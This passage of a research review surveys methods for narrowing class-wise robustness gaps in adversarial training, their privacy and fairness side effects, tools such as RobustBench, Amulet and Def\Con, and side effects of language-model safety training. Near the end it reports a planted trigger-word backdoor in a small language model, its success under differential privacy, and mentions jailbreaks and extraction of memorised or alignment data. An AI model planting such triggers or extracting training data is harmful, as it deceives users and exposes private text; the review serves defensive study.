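Xu and colleagues also tried an older debiasing method, which adds weight to the class with the highest robust error. On CIFAR-10, it lowered worst-class robust error only to 80.1% and raised average standard error to 19.2%.

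### Why reweighting could not fix boundary error

Reweighting greatly reduced the worst standard error but hardly changed the worst boundary error. To find out why, Xu and colleagues trained a series of networks with increasing weight on boundary error for deer alone, up to 4.5 times that of the other classes. Boundary error on deer fell but standard error rose, so deer did not become more robust relative to other classes.

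The definition of boundary error suggests how this can happen. The boundary term in the loss, like the TRADES penalty, doesn't depend on whether the prediction is correct, so a network can reduce it by classifying a deer as a horse both before and after the image is perturbed. That image then counts towards standard error instead of boundary error, and robust error stays the same.

When the researchers instead trained on the deer class with an ε up to 2.5 times the usual size, boundary error and robust error fell, and standard error did not rise.

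The one-feature example of a compact class and a wide class shows why training the wide class with a larger ε can narrow the gap. Training both classes with ε = 1 put the boundary at −0.34. Training the wide class with ε = 2 instead moves the best boundary to −0.58, further from the wide class. Against an attack with ε = 1, the wide class's robust error then falls from 12.1% to 9.8%, while the compact class's rises from 4.8% to 7.8%. The gap shrinks from 7.3 points to 2.0, and the average error rises from 8.5% to 8.8%. In this example, the classes share only a boundary, so moving it to reduce the wide class's error increases the compact class's error.

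### Changing the attack for each class

Later methods also vary the attack's strength by class, but not all in the same direction. CFA (2023) gives hard classes a smaller ε than easy ones, the opposite of FRL. A larger ε can push the boundary away from a class, but it also makes the class's images harder to fit, and a deep network may be unable to fit them at all. Which effect is larger could depend on the network and the stage of training.

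CFA also averages the network's parameters over the course of training, leaving out checkpoints that do badly on the worst class. Worst-class robust accuracy can change by nearly 10 points from one checkpoint to another, even when average robust accuracy is stable. A developer who saves the wrong checkpoint could therefore lose most of the improvement from a method meant to close the gap.

Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, let each image determine how strong its attack should be. PGD normally takes all its steps even if the first one already changes the prediction, so it pushes images from vulnerable classes far past the boundary. Balance adversarial training (BAT) stops there:

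1. Run PGD on the training image, for at most ten steps.
2. After each step, check whether the network still classifies the image correctly.
3. Stop at the first mistake. Keep that version of the image and the one just before it, which the network still got right.
4. Train the network to label the earlier version correctly and to give similar outputs on the original image and the misclassified version.

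The two saved images lie on either side of the boundary, so every class supplies examples of similar difficulty. BAT also addresses a second imbalance, which is that attacks tend to make the network misclassify images as one of a few classes. Sun and colleagues found that the classes it most often predicts for adversarial examples tend to have low robust accuracy. BAT therefore adds a term that pushes the network's outputs on both saved images towards equal probabilities for all classes.

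One weakness of BAT is that the network trains on much milder attacks for vulnerable classes than it will face in a test, because images from those classes cross the decision boundary after a step or two.

In DAFA, Lee and colleagues adjust both the loss weight and ε, based on their finding that cats do badly because they resemble other animals. DAFA shifts robustness between similar classes, so a hard class gains robustness mainly from the classes it resembles. Changing only the weights or only ε also raised worst-class accuracy. Because class accuracies fluctuate more than averages, they trained each network three times and averaged the last five checkpoints of each run.

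### Training for the worst class

Other methods change the goal of training from the average loss to the loss on the worst class. Li and Liu (2023), in *WAT*, treat this as a repeated game between a learner, who updates the network, and an adversary, who sets the costs. After each pass through the data, the learner measures the loss on each class using validation images and sets the next weights with the Hedge algorithm:

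weight of class k ∝ exp(s · total validation loss on class k so far)

The constant s controls how fast the weights respond to differences in loss. Suppose s = 0.1 and the loss on cats is always 0.5 higher than the loss on cars. After 20 passes, the total losses differ by 10, and cats have e (about 2.7) times the weight of cars. After 40 passes, they have 7.4 times the weight. A class whose loss stays higher keeps gaining weight, but a brief rise in loss has little effect.

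Li and Liu also include the average loss over all classes as an extra option with its own weight. The average cannot exceed the worst class's loss, so including it does not change the goal, but it keeps some weight on every class. They prove a bound on the worst-class validation loss that tightens with more rounds, but the bound applies to the best checkpoint for each class, which may differ between classes.

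Two more recent methods limit how uneven the weights can become. FAAL, introduced in *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* (2024), computes new weights for every batch. It finds the weights that maximize the network's current loss without moving too far from equal, then trains the network with them.

*Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness* introduces CODAT, which uses a different measure of distance from equal weights and solves for the worst weighting exactly. With K classes, the weights are:

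weight of class k = (1/K) · [1 + √c · (loss on class k − average loss) / SD]

SD is the standard deviation of the class losses, and c limits how far the weights can move. Substituting these weights into the loss gives a simple training objective, the average class loss plus √c times SD. CODAT is therefore equivalent to penalising inequality between classes. Ma and colleagues had earlier done this with a penalty on the variance.

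For example, suppose nine classes have a loss of 1 and the tenth has a loss of 2. The average loss is 1.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. With c = 0.25, the tenth class gets a weight of 0.25 and each of the others gets 0.083, so the hard class counts three times as much as any other.

Nothing in the formula keeps the weights above zero, and this flaw matters for fairness. With c = 0.25, a class whose loss is more than two standard deviations below the average gets a negative weight. Training would then improve the objective by increasing that class's loss. With ten classes, no weight can be negative if c is at most 1/9, but the paper says only that typical values are below 1.

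It also matters which images the losses are computed on. FRL and WAT set their class weights using images kept out of training, while FAAL and CODAT use the training batches. If a network has memorised the training images of every class, its training losses are all low and the class weights become nearly equal, even if the network does much worse on new images of cats than on new images of cars.

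### Sharper labels for hard classes

*Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes the labels instead of the images or weights. An ordinary label assigns 100% probability to one class, such as cat. A soft label spreads some of that probability over the other classes, which usually reduces overfitting but trains the network less strongly towards the correct class.

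The researchers first trained an 18-layer CIFAR-10 network with equally soft labels for all classes, moving 20% of the probability away from the correct class. They then moved only 5% for hard classes and 35% for easy ones. Robust accuracy rose from 24.2% to 30.2% on the hardest class and from 30.9% to 39.1% on the second hardest, while average robust accuracy hardly changed, from 52.1% to 52.4%.

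The full method, anti-bias soft label distillation (ABSLD), trains a small network to imitate the soft labels produced by a larger robust network, called the teacher. This kind of training is known as distillation. ABSLD gives each class its own temperature, as in temperature scaling, to adjust how soft the teacher's labels are. If the teacher's output for an image is 60% cat, 30% dog and 10% deer, a temperature of 0.5 changes this to 78%, 20% and 2%, while a temperature of 2 changes it to 47%, 33% and 19%.

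All temperatures start at 1. After each pass through the training data, ABSLD compares the small network's loss on each class with the average over all classes:

new temperature = old temperature − 0.1 · (loss on class k − average loss) / largest difference for any class

Hard classes therefore get sharper labels and easy classes get softer ones, with temperatures kept between 0.5 and 5. The method uses separate temperatures for unmodified and perturbed images because a class can lag on one but not the other.

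These adjustments also help without a teacher. Adjusting ordinary soft labels by class raised the worst class's robust accuracy from 18.0% to 25.7%, but lowered average robust accuracy by 1.1 points. Fixing the temperatures by hand, at 0.5 for hard classes and 5 for easy ones, lowered ABSLD's average robust accuracy from 50.3% to 45.3% and its worst-class robust accuracy from 31.0% to 24.4%.

### The methods compared

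Zhao and colleagues compared most of these methods on CIFAR-10, using an 18-layer network and AutoAttack. The table gives accuracy in percent. "Distillation only" is RSLAD, which uses the same teacher as ABSLD but doesn't adjust the temperatures.

| Training method | Standard, average | Standard, worst | Robust, average | Robust, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.6 | 86.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
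| PGD | 84.0 | 63.9 | 46.4 | 16.8 |
| TRADES | 81.5 | 67.6 | 48.2 | 25.9 |
| FRL | 82.3 | 64.6 | 46.5 | 28.1 |
| BAT | 86.7 | 72.3 | 48.2 | 20.7 |
| CFA | 78.6 | 63.6 | 50.4 | 26.7 |
| DAFA | 82.1 | 67.6 | 48.1 | 29.0 |
| WAT | 81.1 | 69.4 | 46.0 | 29.5 |
| Distillation only | 82.9 | 66.3 | 51.3 | 25.5 |
| ABSLD | 83.0 | 68.1 | 50.3 | 31.0 |

The size of the improvement depends heavily on the baseline. TRADES raises worst-class accuracy by 9.1 points over PGD, although it wasn't designed to improve fairness. Compared with TRADES, FRL adds only 2.2 points and lowers two of the other three figures, all but average standard accuracy. DAFA adds 3.1 points with almost no loss in average accuracy, one of the smallest losses among the methods in the table.

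The fairest comparison for ABSLD is with distillation alone, since both use the larger network. Adjusting the temperatures raised worst-class robust accuracy by 5.5 points, lowered average robust accuracy by 1 point and slightly raised both worst-class and average standard accuracy. When Zhao and colleagues also gave hard classes larger weights and a larger ε, worst-class robust accuracy reached 35.0% and average robust accuracy fell to 49.2%. They do not report standard accuracy for this version.

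BAT has the best standard accuracy of the robust models, on average and for the worst class, but its worst-class robust accuracy is below TRADES's. This fits its use of milder attacks in training. CFA, which gives hard classes a smaller ε, improves the worst class by less than a point over TRADES. FRL and DAFA, which can give hard classes a larger ε, do somewhat better. The methods differ in too many other ways for these results to show whether a smaller or larger ε is better for hard classes.

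CODAT is missing from this table, but its paper also used AutoAttack and an 18-layer network. In those tests, CODAT reached 32.3% on the worst class and 46.6% on average, compared with 30.9% and 46.8% for WAT. *Towards Fairness-Aware Adversarial Learning* reports that FAAL beat both CFA and WAT on the worst class, with a smaller loss of average robustness.

Differences of a point or two between the best methods mean little, because with 1,000 test images per class, an accuracy of 30% has a standard error of about 1.4 points even before accounting for variation between training runs. The two comparisons also give different worst-class standard accuracies for FRL, 64.6% in one and 71.1% in the other.

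Even the best repair leaves a wide gap between the worst class and the average. Under attack, ABSLD's accuracy on its worst class is 19 points below its average, and the version with added weights and budgets is 14 points below. Without an attack, no robust model in the table comes close to the standard model's worst-class accuracy of 86.3%.

Datasets with more classes are harder still. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so Zhao and colleagues averaged robust accuracy over the worst tenth of the classes. The average was 3.2% for TRADES and 5.6% for ABSLD. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, ABSLD raised the average from 0.9% to 2.3%.

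### Making the best classes worse

A model can narrow the accuracy gap between classes just by doing worse on the easy ones, which philosophers call levelling down. Sun and colleagues object that FRL helps weak classes by reducing accuracy on the strong ones.

Benz and colleagues tried to narrow the gap by reweighting the classes during training. They started with equal weights and, after each pass through the data, added 0.05 to the weight of every class with below-average accuracy and subtracted 0.05 from the rest. With adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the worst class, cats, went from more than 30 points below the average robust accuracy to about 15 points below. But the average fell from 48.8% to 40.2%. Cats gained about 7 points, so the other nine classes must have lost an average of about 10 points.

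The class gap can be narrowed with little or no loss of average robustness. In Xu and colleagues' tests, FRL's combined version lowered both worst-class and average robust error, so any losses in other classes were smaller than the gains. Li and Liu trained CIFAR-10 networks with TRADES and varied the weight of the weakest class, where equal weighting would give each class 0.1. Increasing the weight from 0.05 to 0.15 raised worst-class robust accuracy by 23.1% and lowered the average by only 0.09%. Increasing it from 0.15 to 0.25 lowered both, by which point a different class had probably become the worst.

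Because of levelling down, a narrower gap is an improvement only if worst-class accuracy also rises. Some papers combine fairness and accuracy into a single score, which can hide levelling down. Zhao and colleagues divide the standard deviation between classes by the average accuracy. A model with 20% robust accuracy on every class would get a perfect score of zero, even though ABSLD has higher robust accuracy on all ten classes.

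Li and Liu's score is the relative gain in worst-class accuracy minus the relative loss in average accuracy. CODAT's "fairness elasticity coefficient" is e raised to the power of that score. Both measures become unstable when the worst class starts near zero. On CIFAR-100, CODAT raised worst-class robust accuracy from 1% to 2%, a difference of one test image, and scored 2.81. On CIFAR-10, CODAT raised it from 18.8% to 32.3% but scored only 2.03.

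Worst-class accuracy can be misleading too, because it doesn't count images that the model wrongly assigns to that class. In a test without adversarial training, Benz and colleagues gave cats 100 times the weight of other classes. Accuracy on cats rose from 83.7% to 97.0%, while overall accuracy fell from 92.9% to 60.9%. The network had presumably learned to label ambiguous images as cats. Some false alarms may be acceptable in a driving system that must not miss pedestrians, but this many would make the system useless.

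### Could fairness make hard classes less private?

Chang and Shokri found that fairness constraints can increase membership leakage, most of all for the disadvantaged groups the constraints are meant to help. To equalise error rates, a model may memorise some of those groups' training examples. They studied models without adversarial training, and groups of people rather than image classes, but most of the methods above also increase the influence of hard examples on training.

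Reducing the class gap could either raise or lower privacy leakage in robust models, because leakage depends on the difference between training and test accuracy. Suppose an attacker guesses "member" whenever the model classifies a perturbed image correctly, and a repair lowers robust error on test images of cats from 82.7% to 69.5%, as FRL did for the worst class. If the model classifies 96% of perturbed training images of cats correctly both before and after the repair, the attack's accuracy falls from 89% to 83%. But if the repair also raises that share from 70% to 96%, the attack's accuracy rises from 76% to 83%, so the class becomes easier to attack even though the model classifies it more accurately.

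Closing the gap by lowering accuracy on the easy classes could increase privacy leakage for those classes too. If robust accuracy on new images of cars falls by 10 points and the network fits its training images as closely as before, the same attack becomes 5 points more accurate on cars.

Softening labels may be safer for privacy than adding weight. Zhao and colleagues compared the loss on training and test images late in training. In every class, the difference was smaller with ABSLD than with a method that adjusts the treatment of images. They present this as evidence of less overfitting, but it also matters for privacy because a loss-threshold attack exploits the same difference. However, if a teacher was trained on the same images, its labels may pass on some of what it memorised.

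None of the papers behind these methods appears to report a membership attack. Xu, Benz, Zhao and their colleagues all evaluate their repairs by accuracy alone, so it is unknown whether any repair in the table makes cat images easier or harder to identify as training data. Adding differential privacy would limit the leak, but its clipping step reduces the influence of hard images, while many of these repairs are meant to increase it.

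## Why were these costs missed, and who measures them now?

Researchers missed the privacy leakage and the accuracy gaps between classes because they judged robust models by average accuracy, which measures neither. The best-known leaderboard for defences still uses average accuracy. Newer software can test a model for several side effects at once, but measurement of these two is still incomplete. For language models, there is some evidence on memorised text and dialects but almost none on membership leakage.

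### What researchers measured, and when

Mądry and colleagues judged their 2017 models by their average accuracy on unmodified images and under attack. The tests that later exposed the other costs already existed. Shokri and colleagues had published their membership inference attack in 2016, a year before PGD training. Song and colleagues, including Shokri, published the first reports of such attacks on adversarially trained models in 2019.

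Anyone who had evaluated a robust CIFAR-10 model already had its prediction for every test image, so they could have measured the class gap by sorting the mistakes by class. Xu, Benz and their colleagues reported per-class results in 2020.

These costs may have been noticed late partly because researchers were still working out whether the robust accuracy figures were right. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) counted more than 3,000 papers on adversarial examples and found that many published defences were much weaker than reported. One model had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, cut this to 18.5%, and restarting one of the four 30 times cut it to 7.4%.

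### What the RobustBench leaderboard shows

Croce and colleagues set up the RobustBench leaderboard to fix that problem. In April 2026, its CIFAR-10 table had 99 entries. Each entry gave the model's standard accuracy, its robust accuracy under AutoAttack and under the best known attack, and details such as the network design and any extra training data. The table had no column for individual classes or for privacy.

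The table below lists four of the entries, with accuracy in percent at an ε of about 8/255.

| Rank | Model | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Best entry, trained with 300 million generated images | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| 67 | TRADES | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| 79 | PGD training, from Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 99 | Standard model | 94.78 | 0.0 |

Lower standard accuracy is the only side effect the leaderboard shows, and developers have nearly eliminated it. Mądry and colleagues' model is 7.6 points less accurate than the standard model on unmodified images. The best entry is only 1.1 points less accurate, though it is also a much larger network. The leaderboard doesn't show whether privacy leakage and accuracy gaps between classes have shrunk too.

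Adding worst-class accuracy would take almost no extra work, because AutoAttack already gives a result for every test image. A simple membership attack would also take little work, since the CIFAR-10 training images are public and RobustBench offers more than 80 of its models for download. LiRA would take far more computation because it requires training many shadow models.

### A one-off check of fairness and privacy

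Croce and colleagues examined both costs once, in the 2021 version of their paper, when they used the downloadable models to study how robustness relates to several other properties. The table gives their main results for CIFAR-10 models trained against attacks with a per-pixel limit.

| Property | Result |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on corrupted images and images from other sources | Higher in more robust models |
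| Calibration (whether confidence matches accuracy) | Worse than in the standard model |
| Recognising that an image belongs to none of the classes | Worse than in the standard model |
| Differences in robust accuracy between classes | Smaller, relative to the average, in more robust models |
| Membership leakage | Mixed |

The class result is less reassuring than it looks because Croce and colleagues, like Zhao and colleagues, divided the standard deviation of accuracy between classes by the average accuracy. This measure falls if the average rises while the spread stays the same. With a standard deviation of 18 points, it is 0.40 for a model with an average of 45% and 0.30 for one with an average of 60%. The worst class probably does better in the second model, but accuracy varies just as much between classes.

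The comparison also covers only robust models, so it can't show whether adversarial training widened the gap. Among the methods compared, MART, a variant of adversarial training, had noticeably larger differences between classes than others with similar robust accuracy (around 57%).

To measure privacy leakage, Croce and colleagues attacked each model using its confidence on perturbed training and test images. Leakage varied widely and was not strongly linked to robust accuracy, and some robust models leaked less than a standard model. They found that the generalisation gap explained most of the variation, and suggest that early stopping and similar techniques had reduced leakage.

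This is good evidence that the large leak Song and colleagues measured in 2019 is not inevitable. Perturbing the images weakens the attack on standard models, so if anything the comparison was biased against robust models. But the comparison used average attack accuracy, and Li and colleagues' later test with LiRA still found clearly more leakage from PGD and TRADES models than from standard ones.

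Neither analysis became part of the leaderboard. Croce and colleagues planned to add new datasets, new kinds of attack and defences that adapt while in use, but not measures of per-class accuracy or privacy leakage.

### Amulet

*Amulet* (Waheed, Duddu and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library for measuring how a defence against one risk affects others. The library covers eight risks, including adversarial examples, membership inference, copying a model through queries, and discrimination. A developer can train a model with a defence, then run attacks on it for the other risks. The library uses LiRA for membership inference.

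A developer who ran all of Amulet's tests could still miss the accuracy gap between cats and cars, because the library's fairness measures compare demographic groups rather than classes. Waheed and colleagues cite earlier work on privacy leakage and accuracy gaps between classes, and did not measure either again. They used the library to test two other possible side effects of adversarial training.

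The first was attribute inference, which means inferring a person's hidden attribute from a model's outputs. Duddu, Szyller and Asokan's 2023 survey had listed it as unexplored. Waheed and colleagues tested it on US census records and on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a collection of photographs of public figures. The table gives the attack's accuracy in percent, where random guessing would score 50.

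| Training ε | Census, race | Census, sex | LFW, race | LFW, sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 58.6 | 65.1 | 66.8 | 76.6 |
| 0.01 | 59.6 | 65.9 | 68.4 | 76.2 |
| 0.03 | 60.2 | 66.2 | 68.6 | 75.2 |
| 0.06 | 60.3 | 66.8 | 72.4 | 75.1 |
| 0.1 | 60.6 | 67.4 | 67.8 | 75.8 |

Waheed and colleagues treat changes of less than 5 points as insignificant and conclude that the effect is unclear. The largest change, for race on LFW, disappears at the next ε, and the standard errors in that column are about 3 to 6 points. The census results are small but more regular, since both columns rise at every step. An effect of 2 points may therefore be real, though it would matter little to any one person.

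The second test was model copying, in which an attacker sends inputs to a model and trains a copy on its answers. Waheed and colleagues measured how often the copy agreed with the original, and how often the two were correct when they agreed. On LFW, agreement rose from 88% to nearly 100% as ε increased, but the share of correct answers fell from 84% to 66%. On CIFAR-10, raising ε from 0.03 to 0.1 increased agreement by about 8 points, to 87%, but at 0.1 the original model was only 62% accurate.

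Waheed and colleagues conclude that adversarial training may make models easier to copy. But the result may be specific to these models, if the training made them worse, since a worse model can be easier to copy. For example, anyone could perfectly copy a model that gave the same answer to every input. Waheed and colleagues say further tests with stronger defences are needed to show whether weak training caused the effect.

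### Combining defences

A developer who finds a side effect may want to add a second defence to fix it, but the two defences can interfere with each other. For example, adversarial training tends to erase model watermarks. To watermark a model, its owner trains it to give a secret wrong answer to any image that carries a certain mark, and can later use this behaviour to prove that a suspected copy came from their model. Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *Conflicting Interactions among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, relaxed the settings of both defences but found no settings that preserved both.

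Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, propose a method called Def\Con for predicting such conflicts without running experiments. It asks up to three questions about two defences:

1. Do both act at the same stage, meaning before, during or after training? If so, they conflict if the second one changes the whole model or dataset. Otherwise they are compatible.
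2. If they act at different stages, does the first one rely on a weakness in the model, as watermarks do? If not, they are compatible.
3. If it does, does the second defence remove that weakness? If so, they conflict.

Def\Con correctly predicted seven of eight results from earlier papers. Duddu and colleagues then tested 30 new pairs of defences on Fashion-MNIST and UTKFace, and Def\Con predicted 27 of the results correctly. A simpler rule, which allows only one defence per stage, predicted 16 correctly by the paper's tally, although its text gives 18.

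The 27 correct answers are less impressive than they sound, because always answering "compatible" would have been right for 22 of the 30 pairs. All five conflicts that Def\Con identified involved a watermark followed by a method for removing hidden triggers.

One of Def\Con's three mistakes was to predict that a developer could safely prune an adversarially trained model, which means deleting some of its parameters to remove hidden triggers. In the experiment, pruning cut robust accuracy from 76.6% to 46.0% on Fashion-MNIST and from 37.4% to zero on UTKFace, and changing the settings did not help. But standard accuracy rose on both datasets, so a developer who checked only that figure would think pruning had improved the model.

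Duddu and colleagues also report that three defences can work together, but one of their combinations is hard to call successful. It used adversarial training, a watermark and a method that explains which parts of an image led to the model's decision. On Fashion-MNIST, robust accuracy and the watermark both held up, but the error in the explanations was 0.96, compared with 0.12 for the same method on an undefended model.

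Def\Con offers little help with the privacy leakage and accuracy gaps between classes that adversarial training can increase. The obvious remedies, differential privacy and fairness constraints, usually act during training, as adversarial training does. Def\Con marks any two defences that both act during training as conflicting, and Duddu and colleagues left ten of these pairs untested. Methods that do combine these defences, such as Fair Robust Learning or averaging gradients before clipping, redesign the training process, whereas Def\Con is for defences that a developer uses unchanged.

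Attacks can also interact. Aalto SSG, the research group behind both tools, describes a third project in its summary *Deployment Concerns for ML Systems* (2026). The project is about attackers who help one another, for example by tampering with training data so that a later privacy attack works better.

### Does hardening quietly worsen other properties?

The two costs of adversarial training suggest more broadly that making a model resist one threat tends to worsen properties nobody is measuring. Both costs fit this pattern, since neither was visible in average accuracy.

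But the best-known side effect of adversarial training, a fall in standard accuracy, was public from the start. Mądry and colleagues reported it in 2017.

Adversarial training improves some other properties. In Croce and colleagues' analysis, robust models tended to be significantly more accurate than standard ones on images with everyday damage such as noise or blur, which their training had not targeted. Models trained to resist changes of a limited total size benefited most. Adversarial training can even raise standard accuracy. In Waheed and colleagues' census test, the standard model scored 82.0% and the model trained at an ε of 0.1 scored 83.7%.

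The published record probably also overstates the harms. An unexpected danger in a popular method makes a more interesting paper than a finding of no change, so researchers have more reason to look for dangers and publish them. The two costs discussed here are well known because they turned out to be real, so we can't infer from them how often a search for side effects finds nothing.

To count these effects fairly, researchers would choose which properties to measure before running any tests. They would measure all of them on the same models, include standard models of similar accuracy, and publish improvements and null results along with harms. They would also have to vary the settings, because these can change the direction of an effect. Croce and colleagues found that calibration got worse in models trained against perturbations with a per-pixel limit, but could improve in models trained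 against perturbations with a limit on total size.

Waheed and colleagues give another example, with differential privacy as the defence. They adapted Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to classify sentences as positive or negative, and planted a trigger word in some of the 67,349 training examples to force a chosen answer. The table shows how often the trigger worked, in percent.

| Examples with the trigger | No defence | Privacy budget 8 | Privacy budget 1 |
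|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 673 | 99.95 | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| 3,367 | 100 | 97.3 | 98.6 |

Differential privacy limits the influence of any single example, so it blocks a trigger that appears in a few examples but not one that appears in thousands. The side benefit reported by a researcher who tested only one row would therefore depend on the row, from large in the first to none in the last.

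The closest thing to a fair count of these side effects covers defences for language models. *One Risk Down, Another Up* (2025) reports 166 tests on 32 defended models, each measuring how a defence against one risk changed another. The change was statistically significant in 128 tests (77.1%). Most of those changes increased the other risk, and some more than doubled it.

"Most" of 128 means at least 65, so defences significantly increased another risk in at least 39% of the 166 tests. Chance alone would produce about eight significant results in that many tests at the usual 5% threshold. This supports a weaker form of the claim, that side effects are common and more often harmful than helpful. In 38 of the tests, the defence had no clear effect on the other risk.

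### Language models

Most other work on side effects in language models covers safety training and filters rather than adversarial training. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) compares defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it should refuse. The defences improved safety but could make models worse at ordinary tasks. Simple rule-based filters preserved reasoning ability far better than methods that have the model reflect on its own answer. Methods that query the model several times could become too expensive to use.

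Safety training usually relies on people's preferences between pairs of answers. *More RLHF, More Trust?* (Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju, 2024) tested how training on general preferences, not specific to safety, affected models' toxicity, stereotypes, ethics, truthfulness and privacy. The training did not reliably improve these properties and often made them worse.

Preference training also affects groups of users differently. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) found that it created performance gaps between English dialects but improved the models in several other languages. One possible source of the dialect gaps is the reward model, which is trained on people's choices and scores the main model's answers during training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites a finding that reward models are on average about 4% less accurate on texts in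 African American Language.

*Memorization* (2025) tested how much of several books Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce. The original model reproduced large parts of some of them, but the version trained to follow instructions reproduced almost nothing. Training the second version further on 500 or 1,000 examples raised its extraction rate for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* back to about 90%, close to the original model's. Four books showed no such recovery, but they may not have been in the model's training data. Two probably became available in digital form only after that data ended, and the other two are little known.

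Instruction training therefore seems to hide memorised text without removing it. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. It also shows that a user can bring the text back with little effort. Further training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels made models reproduce long passages of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on computer-generated stories had almost no such effect, probably because those stories were not in the models' original training data. Testing only the finished model would make instruction training look like a privacy improvement.

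The examples used for this later training can leak too. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) recovered significant amounts of them from openly available models, including examples meant to teach safety. Counting only near-identical text would have understated the amount at least tenfold. The result does not show whether safety training exposes the rest of a model's training data.

No published study seems to compare membership leakage in a language model before and after adversarial or safety training. One obstacle is the cost of strong attacks such as LiRA, which need many reference models. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) notes that training even one large language model from scratch is often too expensive for researchers. *Learning the Signature of Memorization in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) presents a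 newer attack that needs only the model's original version for comparison, but its developers have not tested it on models trained with human feedback.

*Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) comes closer. The researchers train models on preferences for helpful and harmless answers, add varying amounts of data that teach the models to protect private information, and check whether the models complete secret phrases planted in advance. Because the researchers keep the amount of harmlessness data fixed, the experiment can measure how privacy training affects safety, but not how safety training affects privacy.
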